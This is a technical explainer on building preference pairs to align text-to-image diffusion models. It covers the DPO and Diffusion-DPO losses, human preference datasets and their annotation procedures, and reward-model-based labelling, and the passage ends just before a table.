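# Building preference pairs to align text-to-image diffusion models

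## How a diffusion model learns from a pair of images

A text-to-image model is a neural network that turns a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Many of the best-known ones, including the Stable Diffusion family, are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. Developers train them on very large collections of captioned images from the internet, so the models learn what captioned pictures look like in general, including bad ones. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) lists the problems that tend to result: miscounted objects, wrong colors, blur, and violent or explicit content.

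Preference tuning is a later and much shorter stage of training that aims to correct such faults. It uses preference pairs, each consisting of two items, usually images for the same prompt. A person or a program has labeled the better item the winner and the other the loser. Developers can obtain these pairs in many ways, which differ in cost, accuracy and what the model learns from them. Most of these differences come from the formula that turns a pair into a change in the network.

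### Adding noise and predicting it

Training a diffusion model means spoiling pictures and having a network estimate the damage. A training program takes an image $x_0$ with its caption $c$, picks a noise level $t$ at random between 1 and some maximum $T$ (often 1,000), and draws random noise $\epsilon$, one number for every value in the image. It then mixes the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

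The quantity $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows. Where it equals 0.25, for instance, the mixture holds the picture at half strength and the noise at 0.87. The network, $\epsilon_\theta$, receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and outputs an estimate of the noise. Its error is the squared distance between estimate and truth:

$$\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2$$

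Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, which the program adjusts slightly after each batch of images to reduce the error. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) proposed this plain squared error in place of a weighted one that follows more strictly from probability theory.

The network can never recover the noise exactly, because many different originals could lie under the same noisy picture. Its best prediction is the average of all the noises that fit, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains. A caption narrows the possibilities. A gray smear captioned "a red fox in snow" has fewer plausible originals than the same smear with no caption, which is how the prompt steers the picture. A separate network, the text encoder, converts the prompt into vectors that the denoising network takes as an extra input. To generate an image, a program starts with pure noise,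 has the network predict the noise in it, removes part of that noise, and repeats this some tens of times. Stable Diffusion does all of this on a compressed version of the image, which saves a lot of computation.

Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 use rectified flow instead. The noisy picture is a straight-line mixture, $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$, in which $x_1$ is pure noise and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The network predicts the velocity $x_1 - x_0$, which points from the picture to the noise, and generation starts at the noise and follows the velocity backward. The training error is again a squared distance, so the preference loss below also applies here, with velocity in place of noise. However, the derivation of the loss needs random steps, and rectified flow normally generates without randomness. *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) solves this by rewriting the flow as a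 random process with the same distribution of pictures at every noise level.

### From a choice to a loss

A preference dataset consists of triplets $(c, x^w, x^l)$: a prompt, a winner and a loser. The usual way to reason about them is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It assumes that every image has a hidden score under its prompt, the reward $r(c,x)$, and that the chance of an image winning depends on its lead:

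$$P(x^w \text{ beats } x^l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,x^w) - r(c,x^l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The chance that one image is preferred over the other depends only on the difference between their rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the first image's reward is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3.

A reward model is a network that estimates this hidden score. Its developers collect human choices and train the network to minimize $-\log\sigma$ of the reward margin, which is the winner's score minus the loser's, over the whole collection. Common examples in this field are PickScore, HPS and ImageReward, which was trained on 137,000 comparisons by Lamba and colleagues' count. According to Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, developers often build reward models on CLIP, which places images and texts in one vector space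 so that a program can measure their similarity.

Once a reward model exists, a developer can tune the generator to score well on it. Unrestrained, the generator soon finds pictures that exploit the reward model's mistakes, so the usual objective includes a penalty for drifting:

$$\max_{p_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta(x|c)}\big[r(c,x)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x|c)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)\big)$$

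The first term is the average reward of the images that the model $p_\theta$ makes for a prompt. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of images has moved from that of the reference model $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model before tuning. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

Pursuing this objective by reinforcement learning takes a reward model, repeated generation during training and a good deal of care. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without all three, at first for language models. They began from the known solution of the objective:

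$$p^*(x|c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)\, e^{r(c,x)/\beta}, \qquad Z(c) = \sum_x p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)\, e^{r(c,x)/\beta}$$

In words, the ideal model multiplies the reference model's probability for each image by a factor that grows with the reward. The number $Z(c)$ then rescales everything so that the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z(c)$ for an image generator, since it sums over every image the reference model could make for the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation around to express the reward through the model:

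$$r(c,x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

Much of the subject of pair-building turns on what happens next. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. The winner's reward contains $\beta \log Z(c)$ and so does the loser's, and because both images answer the same prompt $c$, it is the same number on both sides. Subtraction removes it. What remains contains only probabilities under the two models, and the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) follows when the model in training, $p_\theta$, takes the place of the ideal one:

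$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w|c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l|c)}\right)$$

The $\log Z$ terms cancel because both images in a pair share a prompt, which the loss does not enforce. If the winner and loser came from different prompts, two different and unknown values of $\log Z$ would remain. The cancellation also means that same-prompt pairs cannot be used to learn how rewards compare across prompts. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt, and they prove that equivalent rewards predict the same choices and lead to the same ideal model. For example, adding 5 to the reward of every fox picture and nothing to any bridge picture would not affect comparisons of foxes with foxes or bridges with bridges. This limit is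 harmless for the penalized objective above, because the ideal model stays the same.

### The same loss for a diffusion model

DPO needs the probability that a model assigns to a finished item. A language model provides this directly, word by word. A diffusion model produces an image through a long chain of noisy intermediate pictures, so the image's probability would have to include every chain that could end in that image. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) explains in general terms that a model's denoising error on an image can stand in for this probability, because a bound on the log-probability splits into denoising errors at the various noise levels. The better the network predicts the noise in noisy copies of an image, the more probable that image is under the model.

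Diffusion-DPO, the method that Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds on this. Liu and colleagues lay out the derivation. It starts by defining the reward over the whole chain, from pure noise to finished image, instead of over the image alone. Since $-\log\sigma$ is a convex function, Jensen's inequality then yields an upper bound on the loss that involves one step of the chain at a time, so each update can work on a single random noise level. The steps should come from chains by which the model itself would have arrived at the two images, and those are out of reach, so Wallace and colleagues substituted the noisy pictures that one gets by simply adding noise to the finished images. Each denoising step is a bell-shaped distribution of fixed width, and comparing two of those comes down to the squared distance between their centers. The result, averaged over pairs, noise levels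 and draws of noise, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(-B\,\big[(E^w_\theta - E^w_{\mathrm{ref}}) - (E^l_\theta - E^l_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

$$E^w_\theta = \|\epsilon^w - \epsilon_\theta(x^w_t,t,c)\|^2, \qquad E^l_\theta = \|\epsilon^l - \epsilon_\theta(x^l_t,t,c)\|^2$$

$E^w_\theta$ and $E^l_\theta$ are the errors that the model being tuned makes on noisy copies of the winner and the loser. $E^w_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $E^l_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the reference model's errors on the same two noisy copies. Subtracting them leaves only the change since the start of tuning, so an image that is hard for any network to denoise gets no extra weight. The first round bracket is negative when the model has become better than the reference at denoising the winner, and the second is positive when it has become worse at denoising the loser. Both changes lower the loss. The constant $B$ combines $\beta$,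 the number of steps $T$ and a noise-level weight that most implementations keep constant.

Diffusion-DPO can add noise to any image file, so the winner and the loser may come from another generator, an older version of the same one, or a camera. However, a noised copy of an outside image may not resemble any intermediate picture the model would produce. In *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023) treated generation as a chain of decisions and applied the preference to each step, after estimating that plain DPO over a whole chain of 20 to 50 intermediate pictures would fill more than 100 gigabytes of memory. Their method, D3PO, uses the intermediate pictures from the model's own generation runs, so its pairs must consist of images from that model.

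For each pair, the model in training and the reference model each make two predictions. In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that an update on 2,048 pairs with Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 183 seconds and 57 gigabytes of memory on one Nvidia A100 processor. At that speed, their usual run of 2,000 updates would take about 100 hours on one processor, which is modest compared with training a generator from scratch.

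### One pair in numbers

Suppose $B$ is 10 and the reference model has an error of 1.00 on both images. The model being trained starts out identical to the reference model, so all differences are zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0)$, or 0.693. If training lowers the winner's error to 0.90 and raises the loser's to 1.05, the square bracket becomes $-0.10 - 0.05 = -0.15$, the argument of $\sigma$ becomes 1.5, and the loss falls to about 0.201. Two other outcomes give the same loss.

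| State of the model | Winner's error | Loser's error | Square bracket | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Better at the winner, worse at the loser | 0.90 | 1.05 | −0.15 | 0.201 |
| Better at both | 0.80 | 0.95 | −0.15 | 0.201 |
| Worse at both | 1.10 | 1.25 | −0.15 | 0.201 |

The loss depends only on the difference between how much the model's denoising error has changed on the preferred image and how much it has changed on the rejected one. It therefore doesn't penalize a model for getting worse at denoising the preferred image, provided that the model gets even worse at denoising the rejected one.

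Fu and colleagues showed that this happens in real training by tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the standard loss and tracking the two errors separately. The gap widened as intended, but the errors on winners and losers both increased. In longer runs, automatic quality scores rose at first and then leveled off or fell, and the images developed oversaturated color and odd textures. The same problem occurs in language models. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites about a dozen papers in which DPO lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected answer.

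The cause lies in how the two images affect the same network weights. Li and colleagues worked out the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which an update moves the network. It is the gradient of ordinary training on the winner minus the gradient of ordinary training on the loser, with the difference multiplied by a common factor. Ordinary training on good images alone is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so Diffusion-DPO combines SFT on the winner with SFT in reverse on the loser.

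Raising the error on the loser needs more care than lowering it on the winner. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so training can improve the network only so far on the winner, but it can increase the error on the loser without limit. A larger error on the loser also doesn't point to any particular better picture. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a toy experiment in which valid data occupied only a thin curved region of the space, and DPO moved samples well off that region.

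Whether the push away from the loser also damages the winner depends on the angle between the two gradients. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the winner's and the loser's error. By the first-order analysis of Fu and colleagues, a small update changes the winner's error in proportion to

$$-\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

The winner's error falls if the gradients $g_w$ and $g_l$ are at right angles or point in opposing directions, because their inner product $g_w\cdot g_l$ is then zero or negative. It can rise if they point in similar directions and the loser's gradient is longer. For example, if the winner's gradient has length 1, the loser's has length 3, and the angle between them is 60 degrees, the inner product is 1.5. This exceeds the squared length of the winner's gradient, which is 1, so the update increases the winner's error.

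This is why the loser should be chosen as carefully as the winner. If the two images are almost identical, their gradients nearly cancel, and what remains comes from the details that differ. If they have nothing in common, training against the loser may not harm the winner, but the model then unlearns something that may have little to do with why people preferred the winner. The risk of harm is greatest when the loser shares much with the winner and has the larger gradient.

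Fu and colleagues tested the diagnosis by shrinking the loser's gradient whenever it risked making the model worse on the winning image. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this raised the average ImageReward score from 0.17 with plain Diffusion-DPO to 0.62, with almost no extra computing time. Reducing the loser's share by a fixed amount also helped, but less. These results support the view that the loser's half of the loss causes the harm. The effect was much smaller on the larger Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), where the same repair raised the score only from 1.02 to 1.03.

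### What the first experiments found

Wallace and colleagues trained on Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of users' choices between generated images. They left out ties, about 12% of the comparisons, because the loss doesn't account for them. *ToPO* (2026), which repeats the procedure, reports that this leaves 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts, or about 14 per prompt. Lamba and colleagues report that the tuned version of SDXL improved clearly in visual appeal and faithfulness to the prompt. It beat both the original SDXL and a larger pipeline that adds a second model to refine SDXL's output. A variant trained on an AI system's choices did about as well as the one trained on people's choices. Within a year, Stability AI was using the method commercially on the large base models of Stable Diffusion 3.

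Whether training on the losing images helps depends on the model, as a comparison with SFT shows. Fu and colleagues scored several tuned models on one set of prompts. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, SFT on the Pick-a-Pic winners raised the ImageReward score from −0.05 to 0.66, far above the 0.17 of Diffusion-DPO and slightly above the 0.62 of their own repaired version. For SDXL, SFT lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.85, while Diffusion-DPO raised it to 1.02. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) attributes the pattern in part to the images in Pick-a-Pic, which came from an early SDXL and from Dreamlike, a refined descendant of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Even an average winner was better than the usual output of Stable Diffusion 1.5, whereas SDXL could already do better than many of the winners. A pair of mediocre images still shows which one is better, but SFT can't use that information because it only imitates the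 winner.

### The decisions that a pair-builder faces

Each pair needs a label marking the winner, and a wrong label has an outsized effect because the common weight in the gradient is large for pairs that the model currently ranks against their label and small for pairs it ranks in agreement with it. In the example above, the weight starts at 0.50 and drops to 0.18 once the loss has reached 0.201. If the annotator had confused the two images, the same model would have a loss of 1.70 on the pair and a weight of 0.82, more than four times as large, and the update would push the model in the wrong direction. People, reward models and general vision-language models all serve as labelers, at very different prices.

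The same weight affects which pairs to keep. The example above used $B = 10$, but Li and colleagues give 2,500 as a typical value, so a gap of 0.0006 between the errors has the same effect as the gap of 0.15 did there. Once the model has learned to tell the two images in a pair apart, the pair soon contributes almost nothing, and they argue that this halts training before fine detail has improved. Pairs with a wide reward margin have more reliable labels, but the model may also have the least to learn from them.

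Pairs are on-policy if the model being trained generated the images, and off-policy if the images came from any other source. Rafailov and colleagues assumed that the pairs would come from the reference model. When they don't, the recommended remedy is to run SFT on the winners first and start DPO from the resulting model, which brings the reference model closer to the data. Generating and labeling new images avoids the mismatch but costs more than reusing a public collection.

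Dataset builders must also decide how similar the two images in a pair should be. Two images generated independently from the same prompt differ in many ways, such as composition, color and lighting, and a single preference label does not show which difference led to the choice. Pairs that match visually except in the respect that makes one image better remove this ambiguity, but someone has to construct them.

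The remaining choice is whether the two sides of a pair share a prompt. When they do, $\log Z$ cancels. In a cross-prompt pair, the winner and the loser belong to different prompts, so $\log Z$ does not cancel, but the builder can make comparisons that no single prompt offers. A caption pair keeps one image and compares a fitting text with a less fitting one, so the preference is between texts rather than images.

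## Human comparisons of images made from one prompt

The most direct way to make a preference pair is to show someone two images for the same prompt and ask which is better. Four public collections differ in who made these comparisons. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) logged the choices of people who were generating images for their own purposes on a website. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used annotators who were hired and trained to build ImageRewardDB. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) and *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) also relied mainly on hired annotators for HPDv2 and HPDv3, two successive versions of the Human Preference Dataset.

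| Collection | Judges | Prompts | Image sources | Comparisons | Judges per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | 6,394 website users | 66,798, written by the users | Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL variants, Dreamlike | 968,965 when described in 2023 | 1 |
| ImageRewardDB | Staff of an annotation company | 8,878 user prompts | Stable Diffusion | 136,892 | 1 |
| HPDv2 | 57 contractors | About 108,000 rewritten user prompts and photo captions | 9 generators and photographs | 798,090 | 1 in training set, 10 in test set |
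| HPDv3 | Screened annotators, plus Midjourney users | User prompts and photo captions | 16 generators and photographs | 1.17 million | 9 to 19, except Midjourney data |

HPDv2 contains 433,760 images: four for each of 107,515 training prompts, and nine or ten for each of 400 test prompts. The abstract of Wu and colleagues mistakenly gives this figure as the number of image pairs, and *FestDPO* (2026) repeats the error.

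### Choosing the prompts

Pick-a-Pic's users wrote their own prompts, so the person judging an image knew what it was supposed to show. But some prompts recur many times because the website keeps offering new images until the user changes the prompt. In the version that Wu and colleagues examined, fewer than 2,000 prompts, or 4.7% of the distinct prompts, occurred more than 50 times each and made up 34.9% of the examples. When Kirstain and colleagues trained the reward model PickScore on the collection, they weighted each example in inverse proportion to its prompt's frequency. Diffusion-DPO weights all pairs equally, so the repeated prompts keep their full influence.

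Xu and colleagues instead selected prompts for variety from DiffusionDB, a public archive of 1.8 million user prompts. They used a language model to convert each prompt into a vector, split the archive into 100 batches and linked every prompt to its 150 nearest neighbors within the batch. An algorithm then picked prompts one at a time, scoring each by how many of its neighbors were still unpicked, until it had 100 from each batch. Of these 10,000 prompts, 8,878 ended up with valid annotations.

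For HPDv2, Wu and colleagues took prompts from the same archive but objected to their wording. About 15% of the prompts name the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski, 28.5% mention the art website ArtStation, and many contain contradictions, such as asking for a hyperrealistic Renaissance oil painting. The team had ChatGPT rewrite each prompt as one plain sentence. This makes the images easier to judge but can remove part of the request. In one of their examples, a prompt for an oil painting of the goddess Isis lost any mention of paint. Pairs built on a prompt that omits the medium can't train a generator to follow instructions about it.

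### Producing the images

The images for one prompt can come from several generators or from repeated runs of one. In HPDv2, each training prompt has four images from different sources, and every comparison pairs images from two of them. HPDv3 also compares images from different sources and adds 57,759 high-quality photographs. Ma and colleagues had vision-language models describe the photographs and used the descriptions as prompts, so annotators could compare a generated image with the photograph its prompt describes. Pick-a-Pic mixes several generators and also varies the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image.

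When the two images come from different generators or settings, the label partly reflects which generator or setting is better. Kirstain and colleagues found that users usually preferred Dreamlike to Stable Diffusion 2.1, and a guidance scale of 9 to one of 3. Such patterns are useful for ranking generators, but a model trained on the pairs may mostly learn to imitate one generator's look and avoid another's, whatever the prompt.

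### Asking the question

Pick-a-Pic's procedure is the simplest. The user sees two images and picks one or declares a tie. The website replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again, so a good image can win several pairs in a row. Kirstain and colleagues also tried showing four images, and showing two without a tie option, but two images with a tie option worked best for both user engagement and agreement between raters.

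Annotators for ImageRewardDB did much more work on each prompt. They first classified the prompt and flagged it if it was unclear or harmful. They then rated each of its four to nine images from 1 to 7 on overall quality, match with the prompt, and fidelity (whether objects have the shape they should). They also ticked boxes for specific faults, and marked malformed bodies in about 21% of images. Finally, they sorted the images into five slots from best to worst, with at most two images in a slot. The software rejected any ranking that contradicted the annotator's ratings.

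Ranking collects pairs efficiently, since $k$ images yield up to $k(k-1)/2$ of them. Nine images make 36 pairs, of which at least four must be ties under the five-slot rule. In HPDv2, each ranking of four images produces six pairs, so 107,515 groups became 645,090 training comparisons. But these pairs are not independent. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, the dataset also contains a preference for A over C, even if the annotator never compared the two directly. A ranking also hides any inconsistency that separate comparisons would have exposed.

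Annotators need a rule for images that are good in different ways, such as a beautiful picture that leaves out part of the prompt and an ugly one that includes everything. The written instructions for all three hired teams lean toward the beautiful picture:

- Xu and colleagues ranked fidelity and harmlessness above match with the prompt in most cases. They made an exception for an image that matches the prompt clearly better and is only slightly worse otherwise.
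- Wu and colleagues told annotators to prefer the more attractive and faithful-looking image even if the other fits the prompt better, and to let the prompt decide when the two are similar in appeal.
- Ma and colleagues listed detail, artistry and aesthetics among the criteria and warned annotators not to consider only the match between text and image.

Pick-a-Pic had no such rule, but Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore, which was trained on its users' preferences, often scored the more attractive image higher, sometimes at the expense of faithfulness to the prompt. Because each label mixes several qualities and accuracy seldom takes priority, a developer whose main problem is miscounted objects should not expect general preference pairs to target it.

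### Screening the annotators

Because Kirstain and colleagues could not train their users, they required them to log in with a Gmail or Discord account and initially limited each user to 1,000 choices. They also banned users who judged images implausibly fast, ran several copies of the website at once or generated sexual content.

The other teams used entrance tests. Xu and colleagues rejected candidates who agreed too little with the researchers and with other annotators, and had inspectors double-check every annotation. Wu and colleagues had candidates rank 300 groups of images and hired 61% of the candidates, including some who disagreed with the checkers but could explain their decisions. Seven checkers then reviewed at least 10% of the work. Ma and colleagues asked 20 professional artists to judge 600 pairs, then admitted annotators who matched the artists on at least 16 of 20 randomly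 chosen pairs. These tests exclude careless people but also people with unusual taste, so some of the agreement in the finished dataset comes from the selection.

### How far people agree

In ImageRewardDB, two annotators chose the same image 65.3% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The researchers agreed with one another on 71.2% of pairs. Wu and colleagues report 78.1% agreement for HPDv2, though most of the difference probably comes from the images.

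The HPDv2 figure is for the test set, which includes five generators that the training set lacks. Several of these are weak, and annotators easily agree that a weak image is worse. They agreed on 93.1% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, an early and much poorer model, but on only 65.2% of those between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. For pairs of sources in the training set, which consists of images from four generators and photographs, agreement ranged from 62% to 71%, about the same as in ImageRewardDB.

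A simple model shows what such figures imply about the labels. Suppose that every annotator independently picks the image that most people prefer with probability $q$. Two annotators then agree with probability

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

For $a = 0.781$ this gives $q = 0.87$, close to the 85.0% that Wu and colleagues measured when comparing single annotators with the average ranking. For $a = 0.66$, which is typical of the training sources, $q$ is about 0.78. Since only one person judged each training group, roughly one label in five would go against the majority view. By the same model, the majority vote of nine people would be right about 97% of the time. Real votes do worse because some pairs divide people evenly, and more votes can't settle them.

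Ma and colleagues collected 9 to 19 judgments per pair and trained their reward model only on pairs with a confidence level of at least 95%. By their measure, agreement averages 76.5% in HPDv3 and 59.9% in HPDv2. These two figures can't be compared with the 78.1%, which comes from a different measure. Part of the gain may again come from pairs that are easier to judge, since HPDv3's images range from GLIDE outputs to professional-looking photographs.

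Other people also have trouble guessing what the author of a prompt wanted. Kirstain et al. asked friends and colleagues to predict the choices of Pick-a-Pic users. They scored 68.0%, compared with 56.8% for random guessing, under a rule that gives half a point when either the guess or the user's answer is a tie. The users' prompts only partly expressed what they had in mind. Hired annotators see only the prompt, so their labels reflect what an average viewer likes, which may differ from what the user wanted.

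### What the labels cost

Few teams publish their costs. Wu and colleagues report paying annotators 20 yuan an hour, a little under three US dollars, and checkers 25 yuan. Ma and colleagues give response times for two sample questions, which took annotators 5.7 and 9.6 seconds on average, with individual answers ranging from about 1 to 23 seconds. At the annotators' wage in the first study, judgments that took those average times would cost 0.03 to 0.05 yuan each, or less than one US cent. Judging each of the 851,293 untied pairs in the later release of Pick-a-Pic once would then cost roughly 27,000 to 45,000 yuan.

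This is a lower bound because it leaves out recruitment, training, inspection, the annotation company's margin and every pair the builder later discards. It also assumes low wages and quick answers, but the rating and ranking procedure for ImageRewardDB takes far longer per image. Xu and colleagues spent months designing their procedure and another two months collecting the annotations. Wu and colleagues needed from mid-March to early June 2023.

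Kirstain and colleagues paid no wages, since their users came for the images. Ma and colleagues likewise drew part of HPDv3 from Midjourney, a commercial image generator whose users choose among four images for each prompt. They collected 331,955 of these images and used the users' choices as labels. Researchers who rely on free labels like these have less control over the prompts and the judges.

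### Two production pipelines

Companies that build image generators, unlike the creators of public datasets, want to correct one particular model. Their candidate images therefore usually come from that model and differ only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting noise. These images tend to be similar in quality, and annotators disagree most about images of similar quality. Two Chinese companies address this by keeping only the best and worst images.

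In the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team generated several images for each prompt with different seeds and asked annotators to pick the best and the worst, which became the winner and the loser. Annotators could also mark all the images as unsatisfactory. Without that option, the least bad image of a poor set would become an example for the model to imitate.

Some of Qwen's prompts came with a reference image that showed the desired result. For these, annotators first compared the generated images with the reference. If the generated images differed significantly from it, annotators marked the worst one as the loser, and the reference could serve as the winner. This provides a good winner even for prompts where the model always fails. However, the pair then doesn't compare two images from the same model, and the two images may differ in many ways unrelated to the loser's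 fault.

Meituan's *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company built preference pairs from human scores. It took real user queries from public datasets, grouped and cleaned them, and balanced them across categories. It then generated six images per prompt, and an annotation team scored each image from 1 to 5. The team discarded images scored 3 and paired winners (4 or 5) with losers (1 or 2).

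Scoring drops some prompts that picking the best and worst images would keep. If all six images for a prompt are good, picking the best and worst still produces a pair, and the model will learn to avoid a good image. Scoring produces no pair, because no image falls into the losing group. If three images are good and three are bad, scoring can produce up to nine pairs, while picking the best and worst produces one. Scoring therefore concentrates the data on prompts where the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. But it depends on annotators using the scale consistently, and a strict annotator may give a 3 to an image that a lenient one would give a 4.

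Neither company isolates the effect of its pairs. Meituan reports that 4,000 updates of DPO significantly lowered the rate of bad images, but gives no figure. Qwen reports that its score on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects, numbers, colors and positions, rose from 0.87 to 0.91. But this gain includes the effect of a second stage of reinforcement learning with a reward model, so the human pairs may account for only part of it.

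### What a shared prompt provides, and its price

Every label in these collections comes from a person who judged images made from one prompt. The annotator never had to decide whether a decent picture of a difficult scene is better than an excellent picture of an easy one, because the prompt's subject and difficulty affect both images equally. The unknown term $\log Z(c)$ also depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the DPO loss.

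Even when comparisons are clean, one score per image may not explain people's choices. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, point out that human preferences can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. The Bradley-Terry model rules this out. Cycles can arise even when each person is consistent. If one user ranks three images A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. A dataset that pools many people's choices can contain such cycles, and the standard loss treats them as noise.

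Pick-a-Pic includes anonymous user identifiers, which make it possible to model individual tastes. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) does this for the 631 most active users, holding out 50 pairs from each for testing. HPDv2 can't be used this way because Wu and colleagues did not record which annotator made each choice.

Each comparison also conveys very little. A choice between two images carries at most one bit of information, and disagreement reduces how much of it applies to other people. If two people agree with probability $a$, and each image is equally likely to win beforehand, then one person's choice reveals

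$$1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

bits about the other's. This is 0.24 bits at 78% agreement and less than 0.08 at 66%. Xu and colleagues' annotators also recorded what was wrong with each image, in their ratings and checkboxes, but the standard loss has no place for that information.

Finally, the images in a preference dataset become outdated as new generators appear. Ma and colleagues trained the same reward model on different collections and tested it on HPDv3, which includes newer generators such as FLUX. Trained on HPDv2 alone, the model predicted 82.3% of human choices on HPDv2's own test set but only 66.6% on HPDv3's. Training on the Pick-a-Pic or ImageReward data gave 64.9% and 63.4% on HPDv3, while training on their full mixture gave 76.9%. The mixture had an advantage because it included data collected in the same way as the test set, but the gap between it and the older collections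 is large.

Researchers still use the 2023 data. Hu and colleagues tuned their models on Pick-a-Pic in 2026, partly because a common dataset makes methods comparable. A company that wants human judgments of its current model's mistakes has to collect new ones as the model improves, and this recurring expense is a strong reason to label with other models instead.

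## Labels from reward models and vision-language models

To label pairs without people, a developer generates several images for each prompt, scores each image with a reward model, and makes the higher-scoring image of each pair the winner. Scoring four images this way labels six pairs. The reward model is reusable, so one round of human labeling can serve many later datasets.

### Building Syn-Pic

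In *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation*, Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called Syn-Pic. They took about 58,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic and generated one image per prompt with each of SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, PixArt-Σ and Stable Cascade. They then rated the 232,000 images with five scoring models. Four of these (HPSv2.1, MPS, PickScore and ImageReward) predict human choices, and VQAScore estimates how likely it is that the prompt describes the image.

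Scorers use different scales, so averaging their raw scores would give some of them more influence than others. Karthik and colleagues counted wins instead. Under each of the $n = 5$ scorers, each of the $k = 4$ images meets the other three, which makes 15 comparisons per image. If image $i$ wins $C_i$ of them, its win share is

$$\varphi_i = \frac{C_i}{n(k-1)}$$

The win shares determine the ranking of the four images. Five scorers can also produce the preference cycles that Hu and colleagues describe, and counting wins turns such a cycle into a tie or near-tie.

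### Four images, six pairs

Suppose a scorer gives images A, B, C and D scores of 2.0, 1.8, 1.7 and 0.2, so three are good and one is bad. A developer who keeps only the best and worst images gets one pair, A over D, and discards B and C.

Keeping all six pairs from the four images uses every image but discards the differences between their scores. At the start of training, Diffusion-DPO weights every pair equally, so it pushes A and B apart (a gap of 0.2) as strongly as A and D (a gap of 1.8). C wins one of its pairs and loses two, so on balance the model learns to avoid C, although C is nearly as good as A. The same would happen if C had scored 0.3.

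Karthik and colleagues addressed part of this problem with a loss called RankDPO, which weights the pairs. Write $s_i = E^i_{\mathrm{ref}} - E^i_\theta$ for the model's improvement over the reference model in denoising image $i$, and $\rho_i$ for the image's rank, with 1 as the best. For one prompt and noise level, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RankDPO}} = -\sum_{\rho_i < \rho_j} \Delta_{ij}\,\log\sigma\big(B\,(s_i - s_j)\big)$$

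$$\Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\varphi_i} - 2^{\varphi_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\rho_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\rho_j)}\right|$$

Each term in the sum is the Diffusion-DPO loss for one pair, multiplied by $\Delta_{ij}$. The first factor of $\Delta_{ij}$ grows with the difference in win share. The second factor is large when the pair includes a top-ranked image and small when both images are near the bottom. The formula comes from research on search engines, where mistakes at the top of a list matter most.

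Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, used the size of the gap between two images' reward scores, not just which score was higher. Their method, CaPO, converts each score $r_i$ into an average win rate $R_i$, the mean of $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$ over the other images for the prompt. The loss for a pair is $\big(R_w - R_l - \beta(s_w - s_l)\big)^2$, which is lowest when the model's separation of the two images, $\beta(s_w - s_l)$, equals the difference in their win rates, and rises if the model separates them further.

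The table applies both methods to the example, with base-2 logarithms for RankDPO. In the third column, all five scorers rank the images in the order A, B, C, D. In the fourth, they all put D last but split three to two on each pair among A, B and C.

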